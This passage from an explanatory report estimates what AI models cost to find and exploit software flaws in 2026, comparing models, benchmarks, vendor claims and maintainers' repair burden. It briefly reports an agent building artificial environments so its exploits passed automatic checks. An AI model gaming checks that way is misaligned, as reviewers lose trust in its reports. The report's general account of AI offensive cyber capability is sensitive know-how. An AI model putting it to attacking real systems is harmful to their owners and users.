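If s is one half and p is one in 1,000, the chance is 32 per cent after 1,000 runs and 48 per cent after 3,000, and it never exceeds 50 per cent.

| | What another run adds | What a larger budget buys |
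|---|---|---|
| Independent tries | The same chance as the run before | Success sooner or later |
| Saturated tries | Mostly repeats | A few more flaws, at a rapidly rising cost |
| Tries with zero chance | Nothing, or false alarms | Nothing, unless it pays for a different kind of run or a better model |

Breunig's argument fits the first row, and antirez's fits the other two. A searcher who has found nothing can't be certain which row applies, but each failure makes it less likely that the model can find the flaw. In the example, 100 failed runs lower that probability only from 50 to about 48 per cent, but 3,000 lower it to about 5 per cent. Many failures can therefore be a reason to stop, which they never are in a pure lottery.

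Repeated failure can't prove that a model has no chance of success. Anthropic's team ran several models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. Mythos Preview gained complete control of ten fully patched programs, or about one for every 700 runs, while Opus 4.6 gained control of none. If Opus had been equally good, the probability of its gaining control of none would have been about one in 22,000, so the difference between the models is real. But Opus's result is compatible with any average chance of success below about one in 2,300 per run. If the chance were one in 10,000, each success would cost an expected $200,000 at $20 a run, so a searcher with $20,000 would probably not get one.

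### Recognising a flaw and finding it

Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that uses a mix of models to find and fix vulnerabilities, published results that seem to contradict antirez. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), he isolated the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had publicised and showed it to small, cheap models. All eight models tested recognised a serious flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, including the smallest model, which cost $0.11 per million tokens.

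The OpenBSD flaw was harder. By Fort's grading, GPT-OSS-120b explained it fully in a single reply and another downloadable model, Kimi K2, explained most of it. The other six did worse, and one called the code robust. Fort and antirez disagree about what GPT-OSS-120b can do with this flaw. They may have given it different instructions or different amounts of code, and a few replies can't settle the matter because the model's answers vary. Still, if Fort's result is right, the model has some chance of finding the flaw once somebody has shown it the right code.

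Fort could choose that code because Anthropic had already published the flaw. Most of the $20,000 in Anthropic's search went on looking in places where the flaw wasn't. The difference between that total and the $50 run is roughly the value of knowing where to look, and Fort's models got this information free. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the models also received hints about the type of bug. Fort himself says he did not test whether the models could find flaws from scratch in a whole codebase.

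At first, the test also included only flawed code, so a model that called everything flawed would have got full marks. After a reader pointed out that one of the small models still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the repaired version, Fort ran six models three times on each version. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs but also flagged the repaired code in 12 of 18, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time.

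False alarms can overwhelm a search, though they matter little when there is only one piece of code to judge. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one of them has a serious flaw. A model that always recognises the flaw but also flags two thirds of the sound functions will produce one correct report and nearly 6,700 wrong ones, and someone has to be paid to sort through them. Most code would presumably set off fewer false alarms than a repaired function that closely resembles the flawed one. Even so, GPT-OSS-120b's three correct answers on repaired code are far too few to show that its false-alarm rate is low enough for a search of this size.

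Fort answers that the surrounding system can supply what the model lacks, by choosing what to examine and checking the results. He argues that many adequate searchers who look everywhere will find more bugs than one brilliant searcher who has to guess where to look. In a follow-up, *System Over Model*, AISLE reported scanning entire codebases without telling the models where to look. Models as small as the cheapest one in Fort's test repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw. The scans also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed, and unconfirmed candidates in OpenBSD.

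That is much better evidence than the first test, and it shows that cheap models can find some flaws in important software, though not that they can find all of them. A thousand adequate searchers will beat one brilliant searcher when each has some chance of seeing the flaw, but adding searchers doesn't help if none of them can see it. AISLE also has a commercial interest in concluding that the system matters more than the model, just as Anthropic has one in concluding the opposite.

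### Longer runs or more of them

A larger budget can pay for longer runs as well as more of them. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular tested the effect of run length in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per run on its own set of security exercises. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. About 8 per cent of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The runs still cost only about $10 on average and less than $60 at most.

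In AISI's data, each doubling of the budget brought the same gain, which means that returns were diminishing, although Breunig had seen no sign of this. Böhme and Falk found much the same pattern for fuzzers.

AISI and Irregular therefore recommend calculating the cost per success at several budgets. With a very small budget, almost every run fails, so each success is expensive. The cost falls as runs become long enough to finish the task, then rises again as the extra tokens go to runs that have already made a fatal mistake or taken an approach that won't work. Their measurements on difficult tasks followed this pattern. An attacker who wants the cheapest success would stop each run near the budget with the lowest cost per success and start another, if a new run has a fair chance of going differently.

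It is hard to tell from an average success rate whether the search is a lottery that the larger budget wins. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. For the price of one long run, a searcher could buy 25 short ones. If every task has a 5 per cent chance of being solved on each short run, 25 short runs per task will solve about 72 per cent of tasks, and the long run is worse value. But if the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, 25 short runs per task will still solve only 5 per cent. Telling these cases apart requires repeated runs on each task.

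AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reported that no model completed the simulated network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. Ten runs of 10 million tokens would therefore probably all have failed, though they would have cost as much as one run of 100 million, which might have succeeded. So the chance of success can be zero because each run is too short, and paying for longer runs can fix that. This qualifies antirez's claim, since a model that has repeatedly failed may not have reached the limit of its intelligence.

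The number of tokens an agent needs seems to depend on how long the task would take a person. Across 78 security tasks and 211 programming tasks, AISI compared human time with the fewest tokens any agent had needed. A task that takes a person a minute needed thousands of tokens, and an hour's work needed millions. Work that would take a week runs into billions. Tasks varied a lot around this trend, and human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. The comparison also leaves out tasks that no agent solved, which might need even more tokens or might not be solvable with any number.

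### Better models at the same budget

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines where progress between model generations comes from. Its security data cover ten models from April 2025 to April 2026, each run five times on each of 71 tasks. A task counted as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of the five runs. Newer models reached more tasks, especially hard ones, and solved them more reliably. They also used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve, though in the study's other subjects this reduction was less consistent than the gains in reach.

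All ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so the study did not reach the point where more money stops helping on these tasks. On the simulated network attack, which had a limit of 100 million tokens, two of the five models had levelled off. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had probably reached the limit of its ability, while the newest, Mythos Preview, had completed most of the steps. McFadyen and colleagues also told the models when they had succeeded. In a search for zero-days, a program crash provides a similar signal, but many other kinds of flaw don't produce one as clear.

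AISI later compared models on that attack with the same budget of 100 million tokens. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and the earlier version in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be luck. But the newer version also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

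Weaker models got stuck despite having the same allowance. GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from June 2026, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also downloadable, did worse than Sonnet 4.5. A full run with DeepSeek cost $1.19, so a searcher could buy about seventy for the price of one with Opus, but the extra runs don't help if they all stall at the same step. On smaller tasks that DeepSeek and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. The cheaper model is a bargain whenever it can do the task, which supports both Fort and antirez.

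Some evidence from outside security suggests that extra tokens can compensate for a weaker model, but inefficiently. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth as much computation needs about 25 times as much inference computation to match the larger one. Performance also levelled off at some point for models from every period studied, so extra tokens can't always compensate.

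The most relevant recent comparison is probably Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), because it used real software and devices with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Some challenges required a new vulnerability, and Astra found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed. Astra's successful runs also cost substantially less, at the same price per token. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools and access can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

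These results support antirez's point about better models for hard targets, while Breunig's point about spending still holds among searchers with similar models. Total vulnerability counts can't separate the two effects. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations recorded 142 per cent more serious vulnerabilities in April 2026 than their 2025 baseline, and 262 per cent more in May. Mythos Preview had just become available to selected companies, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free usage to the programme that gave them access. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much running them.

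A better model gives its users an advantage only until other people can use one like it. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the best downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones in security work, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It cautioned that this estimate doesn't predict how soon downloadable models will match Mythos Preview. Until they do, defenders with access to Mythos Preview can look for flaws that an attacker with a downloadable model may have no realistic chance of finding, however many runs the attacker buys.

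## How far has the cost of finding and exploiting a flaw fallen?

Prices published in 2026 for finding or exploiting a flaw with AI range from five cents to about $2,000, and the lowest are not always the most recent. To compare them, it helps to split the cost per success into three factors:

cost per success = tokens per run × price per token ÷ chance of success per run

The cost of finding and exploiting a flaw can fall because a model needs fewer tokens, because tokens get cheaper, or because more runs succeed. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer tokens in Irregular's test. Token prices differ a lot between models. In tests by the security company Forescout, commercial models performed best but were expensive, while the downloadable DeepSeek 3.2 handled basic tasks for much less money.

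On hard tasks, the cost has probably fallen mainly because models succeed more often. If an exploit takes ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time, about one run in a thousand succeeds. If a better model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, more than a third of its runs succeed. Making each step less than twice as reliable therefore cuts the cost per success by a factor of more than 350, if the tokens used per run and the price per token stay the same. The effect is usually less extreme because real agents can notice a mistake and go back, but it helps explain how a task that was hopeless can become affordable within one generation of models.

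Better models often cost more per token. If two models use the same number of tokens and one costs five times as much per token, the expensive one is cheaper per success only if it succeeds more than five times as often. That is quite possible if the cheap model succeeds once in a hundred runs, but impossible if it succeeds more than one time in five, because the expensive model would have to succeed more than 100 per cent of the time. Expensive models therefore tend to be better value on hard tasks, and cheap models on easy ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro was far cheaper than Opus 4.5 on AISI's small tasks, which fits this pattern.

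### Two models on the same Firefox flaws

The clearest comparison of two models on one task comes from Anthropic. Opus 4.6 found a set of flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages, and Mozilla patched them in the next version. Anthropic asked Opus to turn the flaws into working exploits, and later gave Mythos Preview the same task. Each model made 250 attempts, five for each of 50 groups of crashes. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus produced 2 working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181. Mythos Preview also partly succeeded in 29 other attempts.

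Anthropic spent about $4,000 on the Opus attempts, or $16 per run and $2,000 per working exploit. If Mythos Preview used as many tokens per run at five times the price per token, each run cost $80, all 250 runs cost $20,000, and each working exploit cost about $110. That is about an eighteenth of the Opus figure, so Mythos Preview would still have been cheaper per working exploit if it had used ten times as many tokens.

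The Opus figure is very uncertain because it depends on only two successes. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about $560 to $16,500 per exploit. Even at the bottom of that range, the cost per exploit would be five times the estimate for Mythos Preview.

These exploits alone would not let an attacker take over a Firefox user's computer. Anthropic ran the JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox, which normally confines what a web page can do, so an attacker would need at least one more exploit to escape it. The 181 successes are successful runs, not different flaws. The $110 covers only writing the exploit, because both models started from crashes that Opus had already found. Even so, that step used to take a median of 22 days in the RAND data.

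Mythos Preview succeeded in 72 per cent of its runs. If a successor never failed but used the same number of tokens per run at the same price, the cost per exploit would fall only from $110 to $80. Any larger saving on this test would have to come from fewer or cheaper tokens.

Two other tests, neither designed by Anthropic alone, compare the same models. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, a set of 898 patched flaws in widely used software. The models had two hours per flaw, and the testers switched off some of the usual protections. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. Mythos Preview's price per token is five times as high, so if both models used the same number of tokens, it would cost about half as much per success. If successes through a different flaw also count, the totals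 are 226 and 36, and Mythos Preview would cost only about a fifth less per success. This advantage is much smaller than the one on Firefox, and it could disappear if Mythos Preview used more tokens than Opus 4.6 in the two hours.

On the other test, ExploitBench, Opus had no successes, so it has no cost per success. ExploitBench covers 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome, and scores each attempt by how far it gets up a ladder of 16 capabilities. All the models could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models got any further, and only Mythos Preview could reliably get past the engine's internal sandbox. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine on 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model did so on any of them under the same conditions. This resembles the ten-step example, in which a model can be fairly good at the early steps and still almost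 never finish. The models had several attempts at each flaw, though, so the chance that a single run succeeds is lower than 21 in 41.

These results from the spring are already out of date. Anthropic reports that a later model, Mythos 5.1, substantially outperforms Opus 5 on all three tests and does at least as well as Mythos 5 across the company's security tests. These tests measure ability, and calculating the cost per success would also require the number of tokens used.

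### The same target a few months apart

Xint, a company that sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, looked for the same flaw repeatedly as models improved. The flaw was a critical zero-day in V8 that was not in the models' training data. In Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, the best model at the time of the first test spent 25 hours and $350 without finding it. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and in September the search took 13 minutes and cost $4.24. (Xint dates the failed search to May in one place and to "eight months ago" in another.)

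The fall from $43 to $4.24 may not hold once failed runs are counted. If the September model finds the flaw in only one run out of ten, its cost per success is $42.40, almost the same as the July price. Xint also tried seven models, and a searcher who didn't know which would succeed might have to pay for several. The testers also knew there was a flaw to find, which an ordinary searcher would not.

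The change from the failed $350 search to the $43 success cannot be expressed as a percentage, because a failed search has no cost per success. One failure is also weak evidence. All seven models were generally available, so an ordinary attacker could have paid the September price. The test is good evidence that this flaw came within reach of small budgets during 2026, but much weaker evidence of how fast prices are falling in general.

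Anthropic's search of FFmpeg with Mythos Preview cost about $10,000. The security company depthfirst later searched the same program for about $1,000 and reported 21 zero-days, or roughly $48 each. depthfirst's *Twenty One Zero-Days in FFmpeg* describes a search with models already available to the company, which had no access to Mythos Preview. Google's Big Sleep team had also recently disclosed 13 FFmpeg flaws, so two well-funded teams had examined the code shortly before depthfirst did.

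If all three teams had been on the same discovery curve, depthfirst should have paid more per flaw than the earlier teams. Its low cost per flaw suggests that it searched differently or in different places, and that AI searches may overlap less than the similarity of their models implies. It also supports Fort's view that the system around a model can make up for a weaker model, at least on some targets.

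It is less clear that the cost of finding each FFmpeg flaw fell tenfold, because Anthropic described several important vulnerabilities and many others without giving a total. If it found about 210, each cost the same as one of depthfirst's. The flaws may also differ in value. The one Carlini and colleagues described in detail had gone unnoticed for 16 years, but they thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

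### From twenty dollars to five cents

The cheapest flaws to find or exploit are those in software that few people had examined and those that somebody had already published. In May 2026, Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* described a search by researchers from the security companies TrendAI and CHT Security. WordPress, the website software, has more than a million add-ons called plugins, many of them maintained by a single volunteer. The search found more than 300 critical zero-days in 72 hours of scanning, at an average cost of about $20 each. The researchers confirmed every one by hand, and the $20 does not appear to include their time.

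The researchers' dashboard logged about 222 million tokens. At $20 each, 300 findings come to $6,000, or $27 per million tokens. That is high for agents that mostly read, since even output from Opus 4.6 cost only $25 per million tokens. Either the researchers used a more expensive model, the $20 includes something besides tokens, or the log covers only part of the work. Depending on the explanation, the token cost of a plugin flaw could have been well below $20.

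Steven Yu of TrendAI warned that the price depends heavily on the quality of the code, and that nobody should expect to find a flaw in any WordPress site for $20. The WordPress core, which every site shares, has had far more scrutiny than most plugins. According to The Next Web's *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress flaws, and AI found the way in*, a researcher named Kues used GPT-5.6 to find a working exploit chain in the core, but it took about ten hours.

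Quantro Security's *The $3 Exploit* (2026) gives a much lower figure, but it excludes the search for zero-days because the agents started from 3,029 published vulnerabilities. They produced a working proof of concept, a program that demonstrates the flaw, for 2,183 of them, or 72 per cent. The median proof of concept took 11 minutes and 308,000 tokens and cost $2.83. Someone attacking a real organisation might still have to make the program reliable and get it past other defences.

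The $2.83 appears to cover only the successes. If each of the 846 failures also cost $2.83, the cost per success would be $3.93. Failures often cost more than successes, because a stuck agent may continue until its budget runs out. If the average failure cost $20, for example, the failures alone would add almost $8 to the cost of each success. The $2.83 is also a median, so half of the successes cost more, and some may have cost far more. Even with these corrections, almost any attacker could afford the price.

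The lowest price comes from an academic study, *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (Ni, Christodorescu and Jia, 2026). It used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, to search Node.js packages for four common types of flaw. Node.js runs JavaScript outside the browser, and its packages are reusable pieces of code, most of them small. The search cost an average of $0.089 per package. The total cost, including failed attempts, came to $0.050 per valid exploit.

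That figure is so low partly because three quarters of the 1,036 packages were already known to contain vulnerable code. The system produced valid exploits for 87 per cent of those, often more than one per package. The other 260 were recent releases that a simple text filter had flagged as suspicious, so testing them was closer to a real search. The system found valid exploits in only 36 of them. At the overall average of $0.089 per package searched, that is about $0.64 per vulnerable package, nearly thirteen times the headline figure. The true cost is probably somewhat higher, because recent packages tend to be larger and therefore cost more to search.

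The cost per success also depends on what counts as a success. The system's automatic checks passed exploits for 84 of the recent packages, which would make each success cost only $0.28. People then rejected more than half of them, often because the agent had built an artificial environment in which the attack worked or had used parts of the package that an outsider can't reach. Ni and colleagues applied strict rules and think some of the rejected cases may be real vulnerabilities.

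Even so, searching a small program now costs very little, whether or not the search finds anything. In another project, GPT-5 examined 2,849 smart contracts (programs that control cryptocurrency), and Anthropic put the cost at $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract. Fort's argument for running cheap models on everything is strongest for targets like these.

### 948 flaws in Linux

The largest recent result comes from much harder software, the Linux kernel, which is the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described how an unreleased model found 948 kernel flaws that would let someone with an ordinary account take complete control of the machine. The system also confirmed the flaws and generated patches for them, and the whole campaign cost $1.2 million at OpenAI's prices for model use. *AI Agents Got Root on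 Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,280 per flaw and reports that the agents built a working exploit for each one.

This price is 64 times that of a WordPress plugin flaw, although the model is newer and presumably stronger. It covers much more work, however, because each success included a working exploit and a proposed repair. An attacker who needed only one flaw might pay less than $1,280, because the first flaws found in a search usually cost the least. But these flaws are useful only to someone who already has some access to the machine, so an outside attacker would first need another exploit.

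The table gives the main figures. The estimates for Mythos Preview on Firefox and for recent Node.js packages rest on the assumptions above.

| Target | Model | Date | What counted as success | Cost per success | Failed runs included? | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched Firefox flaws | Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | Working exploit, browser sandbox removed | About $2,000 | Yes | Anthropic |
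| Patched Firefox flaws | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Same | About $110 (estimate) | Yes | Estimate from Anthropic's counts |
| FFmpeg | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | New vulnerability | Unknown; $10,000 in total | Yes | Anthropic |
| FFmpeg | Models available to depthfirst | Later in 2026 | New vulnerability | About $48 | Probably | depthfirst |
| One V8 flaw | Best of those tested | July 2026 | Finding the flaw | $43 | Apparently not | Xint |
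| One V8 flaw | Best of seven | September 2026 | Finding the flaw | $4.24 | Apparently not | Xint |
| WordPress plugins | Not named | May 2026 | New vulnerability, confirmed by hand | About $20 | Apparently | TrendAI and CHT Security |
| Published vulnerabilities | Not named | July 2026 | Working proof of concept | $2.83 (median) | Apparently not | Quantro Security |
| Node.js packages, mostly known to be vulnerable | GPT-5-mini | 2026 | Exploit accepted by human checkers | $0.05 | Yes | Ni and colleagues |
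| Recent Node.js packages | GPT-5-mini | 2026 | Package with an accepted exploit | About $0.64 (estimate) | Yes | Estimate from Ni and colleagues' data |
| Linux kernel | Unreleased OpenAI model | November 2026 | Confirmed flaw with exploit and patch | About $1,280 | Yes | OpenAI |

The two Firefox rows are the best comparison in the table, because the flaws, the task and the number of attempts were the same. Xint's two prices are for the same flaw, but they can't be read as costs per success without a success rate. The FFmpeg searches had the same target but used different ways of counting. The remaining rows measure different things, so putting the table in date order would not show a meaningful trend. The price would appear to fall 700-fold in a few months, from $2,000 for a Firefox exploit to $2.83 for a proof of concept, and then rise 450-fold with the Linux result. GPT-5-mini, the oldest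 and probably the weakest model in the table, has the lowest price because its targets were the easiest.

Most of these figures also come from companies that sell models (Anthropic and OpenAI) or security products and services (TrendAI, depthfirst, Xint and Quantro). Companies selling protection benefit if attacks look cheap, and those selling search tools benefit if the tools look efficient, so both have good reason to publish their best results and leave out expensive failures. The firm that checked Quantro's findings had also supplied some of the data. Ni and colleagues had less of a commercial stake, although one of them works at Google, and they published enough detail for others to recalculate the price.

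The AI price in the Linux result is about one twenty-third of Ablon and Bogart's rough estimate of $30,000 in labour to find and exploit a flaw. This comparison is probably the best guide to how far the cost has fallen since people did this work by hand. It understates the fall in one respect, because the $30,000 leaves out failed searches and the $1.2 million includes them. It overstates the fall in other respects, because OpenAI's figure covers only model use, not the staff who built and ran the system, and the exploits in the RAND study often had to work reliably on many versions of a product for a paying customer. The targets also differed, so the true ratio could easily be several times larger or smaller.

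A twentyfold fall would matter a great deal to the gang in the earlier example, which cleared an average of $1,000 per attempt and needed fifty targets to break even. If a working exploit for the accounting program cost $1,280, the gang would need only two targets to break even.

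## What does a finding cost once checking and repair are counted?

OpenAI's price of about $1,280 for each Linux flaw includes a proposed patch, but not the time developers need to review, test and release it. A gang with a working exploit can start attacking straight away, while a defender who has paid the same amount to find the same flaw can't protect anyone until the patch is released.

Pesoli and colleagues divide the defender's cost into five parts. C_G is the cost of generating candidate reports, mostly tokens. C_V is the cost of validating them, which means reproducing each fault and removing duplicates. C_I is the cost of establishing impact, or whether an attacker could really use the flaw. C_R is the cost of preparing a repair, including tests and an explanation of what the patch changes. C_T is the cost to the maintainers, the people responsible for the software, of deciding what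 to fix first, reviewing the patch and shipping it. Only the first two parts go into the cost per validated finding:

C_finding = (C_G + C_V) ÷ (N_c × π_s)

N_c is the number of candidate reports, and π_s is the share of them that prove to be vulnerabilities. Someone has to check every candidate, including the false ones, so the checking cost C_V is N_c × h_v × w_v, where h_v is the hours needed per candidate and w_v is the checker's hourly cost. To get the cost of an accepted repair, Pesoli and colleagues add C_R and C_T to the numerator. To get the cost of a flaw with proven impact, they add C_I instead and count only the exploitable flaws.

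If the search costs $20 per candidate and checking each one takes an hour at $150, a validated finding costs $340 when half the candidates are vulnerabilities and $1,700 when only one in ten is. Making the search free would save just $40 per finding in the first case and $200 in the second. With the same checking cost, a model that costs $100 per candidate and is right half the time is therefore better value, at $500 per finding, than one that costs $2 and is right one time in ten, at $1,520.

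### The Firefox reports

In early 2026, Anthropic spent two weeks searching nearly 6,000 Firefox files with Opus 4.6. The model reported its first flaw after twenty minutes. By the time researchers had validated and reported that flaw to Mozilla, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the program. According to Anthropic, Mozilla then asked it to send all its findings in bulk without checking each one, even where the security implications were unclear. Anthropic sent 112 reports. They included 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity.

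So π_s was 22/112, or 19.6 per cent, and Mozilla had to review about five reports for each vulnerability and eight for each serious one. Pesoli and colleagues assume that each report took half an hour to two hours to validate, at $100 to $250 an hour. Validating all 112 would then have cost $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability. This range is illustrative, because neither company has published the hours, but it shows that checking can easily cost as much as the search.

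Anthropic hasn't published the cost of the search either, but it said that finding these flaws was about ten times cheaper than exploiting them. Its exploits cost about $2,000 each, so a rough guess is $200 per flaw. On that guess, checking cost more than searching even at the bottom of the range.

Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 reports described real bugs, and Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) relays Mozilla's statement that it fixed more than 100 bugs found by Claude, 22 of them security flaws. The other 90 reports described faults that Mozilla did not judge to be vulnerabilities. Time spent on these faults raises the cost per vulnerability, but Firefox works better without them. They were probably also quick to check, since Anthropic's reports included minimal test cases, detailed demonstrations and suggested patches, which Mozilla's team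 said made the reports trustworthy.

### Why a crash is easier to check than a broken rule

Most of these reports were easy to confirm because they concerned memory errors. A program makes a memory error when it reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, or keeps using memory it has already given back. No program should do this, so an automatic checker can recognise the error without understanding what the program is for. AddressSanitizer, for example, stops the program when the error occurs and reports where it happened. A model can therefore test a suspected error within moments by running an input meant to trigger it. Carlini and colleagues had found no false alarms in their FFmpeg search when they published.

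Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that earlier models such as GPT-4, when asked to read risky code and point out flaws, raised too many false alarms to be used on a large scale. The newer systems write and run their own test cases, and drop any suspected flaw they can't reproduce.

A logic flaw breaks a rule specific to one program. Suppose a payroll system lets a manager see salaries in another department. This may be a serious leak or company policy, but the program behaves the same way in either case. A checker could catch the flaw only if somebody had first written down who may see what. Pesoli and colleagues give authorisation errors and misplaced trust between components as examples of flaws that depend on what a program is meant to do. Tools can record what the program does, but a person usually has to decide whether it should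 do that. Ni and colleagues' reviewers made such judgements when they rejected more than half of the exploits that had passed automatic checks.

Judging how serious a flaw is is also difficult to automate. Carlini and colleagues report that expert contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 cases. Later figures are less favourable. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers confirmed 1,587 of 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical as real, but only 1,094 as high or critical. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that, among 27 published flaws, only one of the eight that the model rated "critical" kept that rating. One of the other seven was in a program called Temporal Server, whose maintainers rated the flaw low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal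 credential, which is hard to tell from source code alone.

Mozilla avoids most of this cost. It rates memory errors by their symptoms, assumes a determined attacker could exploit any of the serious ones, and generally doesn't build exploits to find out. As a result, its engineers will sometimes repair a flaw that nobody could have exploited, but that may well be cheaper than proving a flaw is harmless.

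A Google report from September 2026 suggests that flaws found by AI deserve more urgent attention than most. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) says these flaws are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. This may partly reflect which code people choose to have the models search. Anthropic's team, for example, prioritized files that handle raw data from the internet.

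### Where the work piles up

Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources and across all releases, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code, while others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed the releases. Mozilla does not say what the work cost. Using invented figures, if 100 people each spent a 40-hour week on it at $150 an hour, it would have cost $600,000, or about $1,400 for each of the 423 fixes. That is slightly more than OpenAI's price per Linux flaw.

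Mozilla has paid staff, owns its code and sets its own release dates. Other companies have also repaired a lot of their own software. In May, Anthropic said customers had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with the help of Opus 4.7, and that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had contained over five times the usual number of patches. Microsoft expected its patch numbers to keep growing for some time.

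Checking and repair work has piled up at open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. Anthropic searches such projects for flaws as part of Project Glasswing, the programme that gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models. By May, several maintainers had told the company that they were short of capacity, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious bugs reported to them. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious bug at two weeks, but that presumably includes only bugs that have been patched.

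Anthropic keeps a public ledger of these findings. Poireault (2026) reports its contents as of 2 November in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total in the ledger | 7,349 |
| Total found, including those not in the ledger | 37,966 |

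VulnCheck, a security company, reports in its harshly critical analysis *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between 8 September and 2 November, while the number marked as fixed rose by only 15.

The ledger probably undercounts repairs. VulnCheck counted 442 entries in the CVE catalogue attributable to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, adds that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits anything that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and patch in their own products. Many maintainers also probably had their reports for less than the customary 90 days, since more than 60 per cent of the ledger's entries appeared after 8 September. But this doesn't explain why so few of the roughly 2,700 older entries were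 marked as fixed in those eight weeks.

Not all of the 4,866 are confirmed vulnerabilities, either. In October, Anthropic said that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, and had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. Anthropic claims that 94.2 per cent of the findings it reviewed were real. One reason for doubt is that these findings were probably not a random sample, a caveat that Help Net Security relays from Echo, a software security company, about an earlier version of the figure. VulnCheck also doubts the figure because of the number of duplicates, but this objection is weaker, because Anthropic counts a bug as real even if somebody else has already reported it.

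Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. By November, he had judged 19 of them not to be vulnerabilities and confirmed six as vulnerabilities of low severity. He had therefore confirmed about one in four of the reports he had finished assessing, close to the share for Firefox. Mozilla's reports, however, included 14 serious flaws.

Checking the reports would not be expensive for the industry as a whole. At Pesoli and colleagues' rates, reviewing all 4,866 open reports would take 2,400 to 9,700 hours and cost $240,000 to $2.4 million. At the upper estimate, one person would need about five years. But only a few people know each project well enough to do the work, and many of them do it unpaid in the evenings. Money helps only if it pays for their time or makes each report quicker to check.

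Pesoli and colleagues therefore argue that whoever runs the search should also pay for validating the findings and preparing the repairs, so that maintainers only have to review them. They suggest measuring success in accepted fixes per hour of a maintainer's time. Sending out unverified reports leaves that work to maintainers. This suited Mozilla, which has its own testing systems and staff to run them, but a volunteer with neither may be worse off accepting such reports.

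### Known and unfixed

Sistany argues that software's exposure now depends on coverage rather than on the cost of finding flaws. Coverage is the number of flaws fixed before a product ships divided by the number identified. If a flaw was identified but not fixed, the maker knew about it and decided to ship it.

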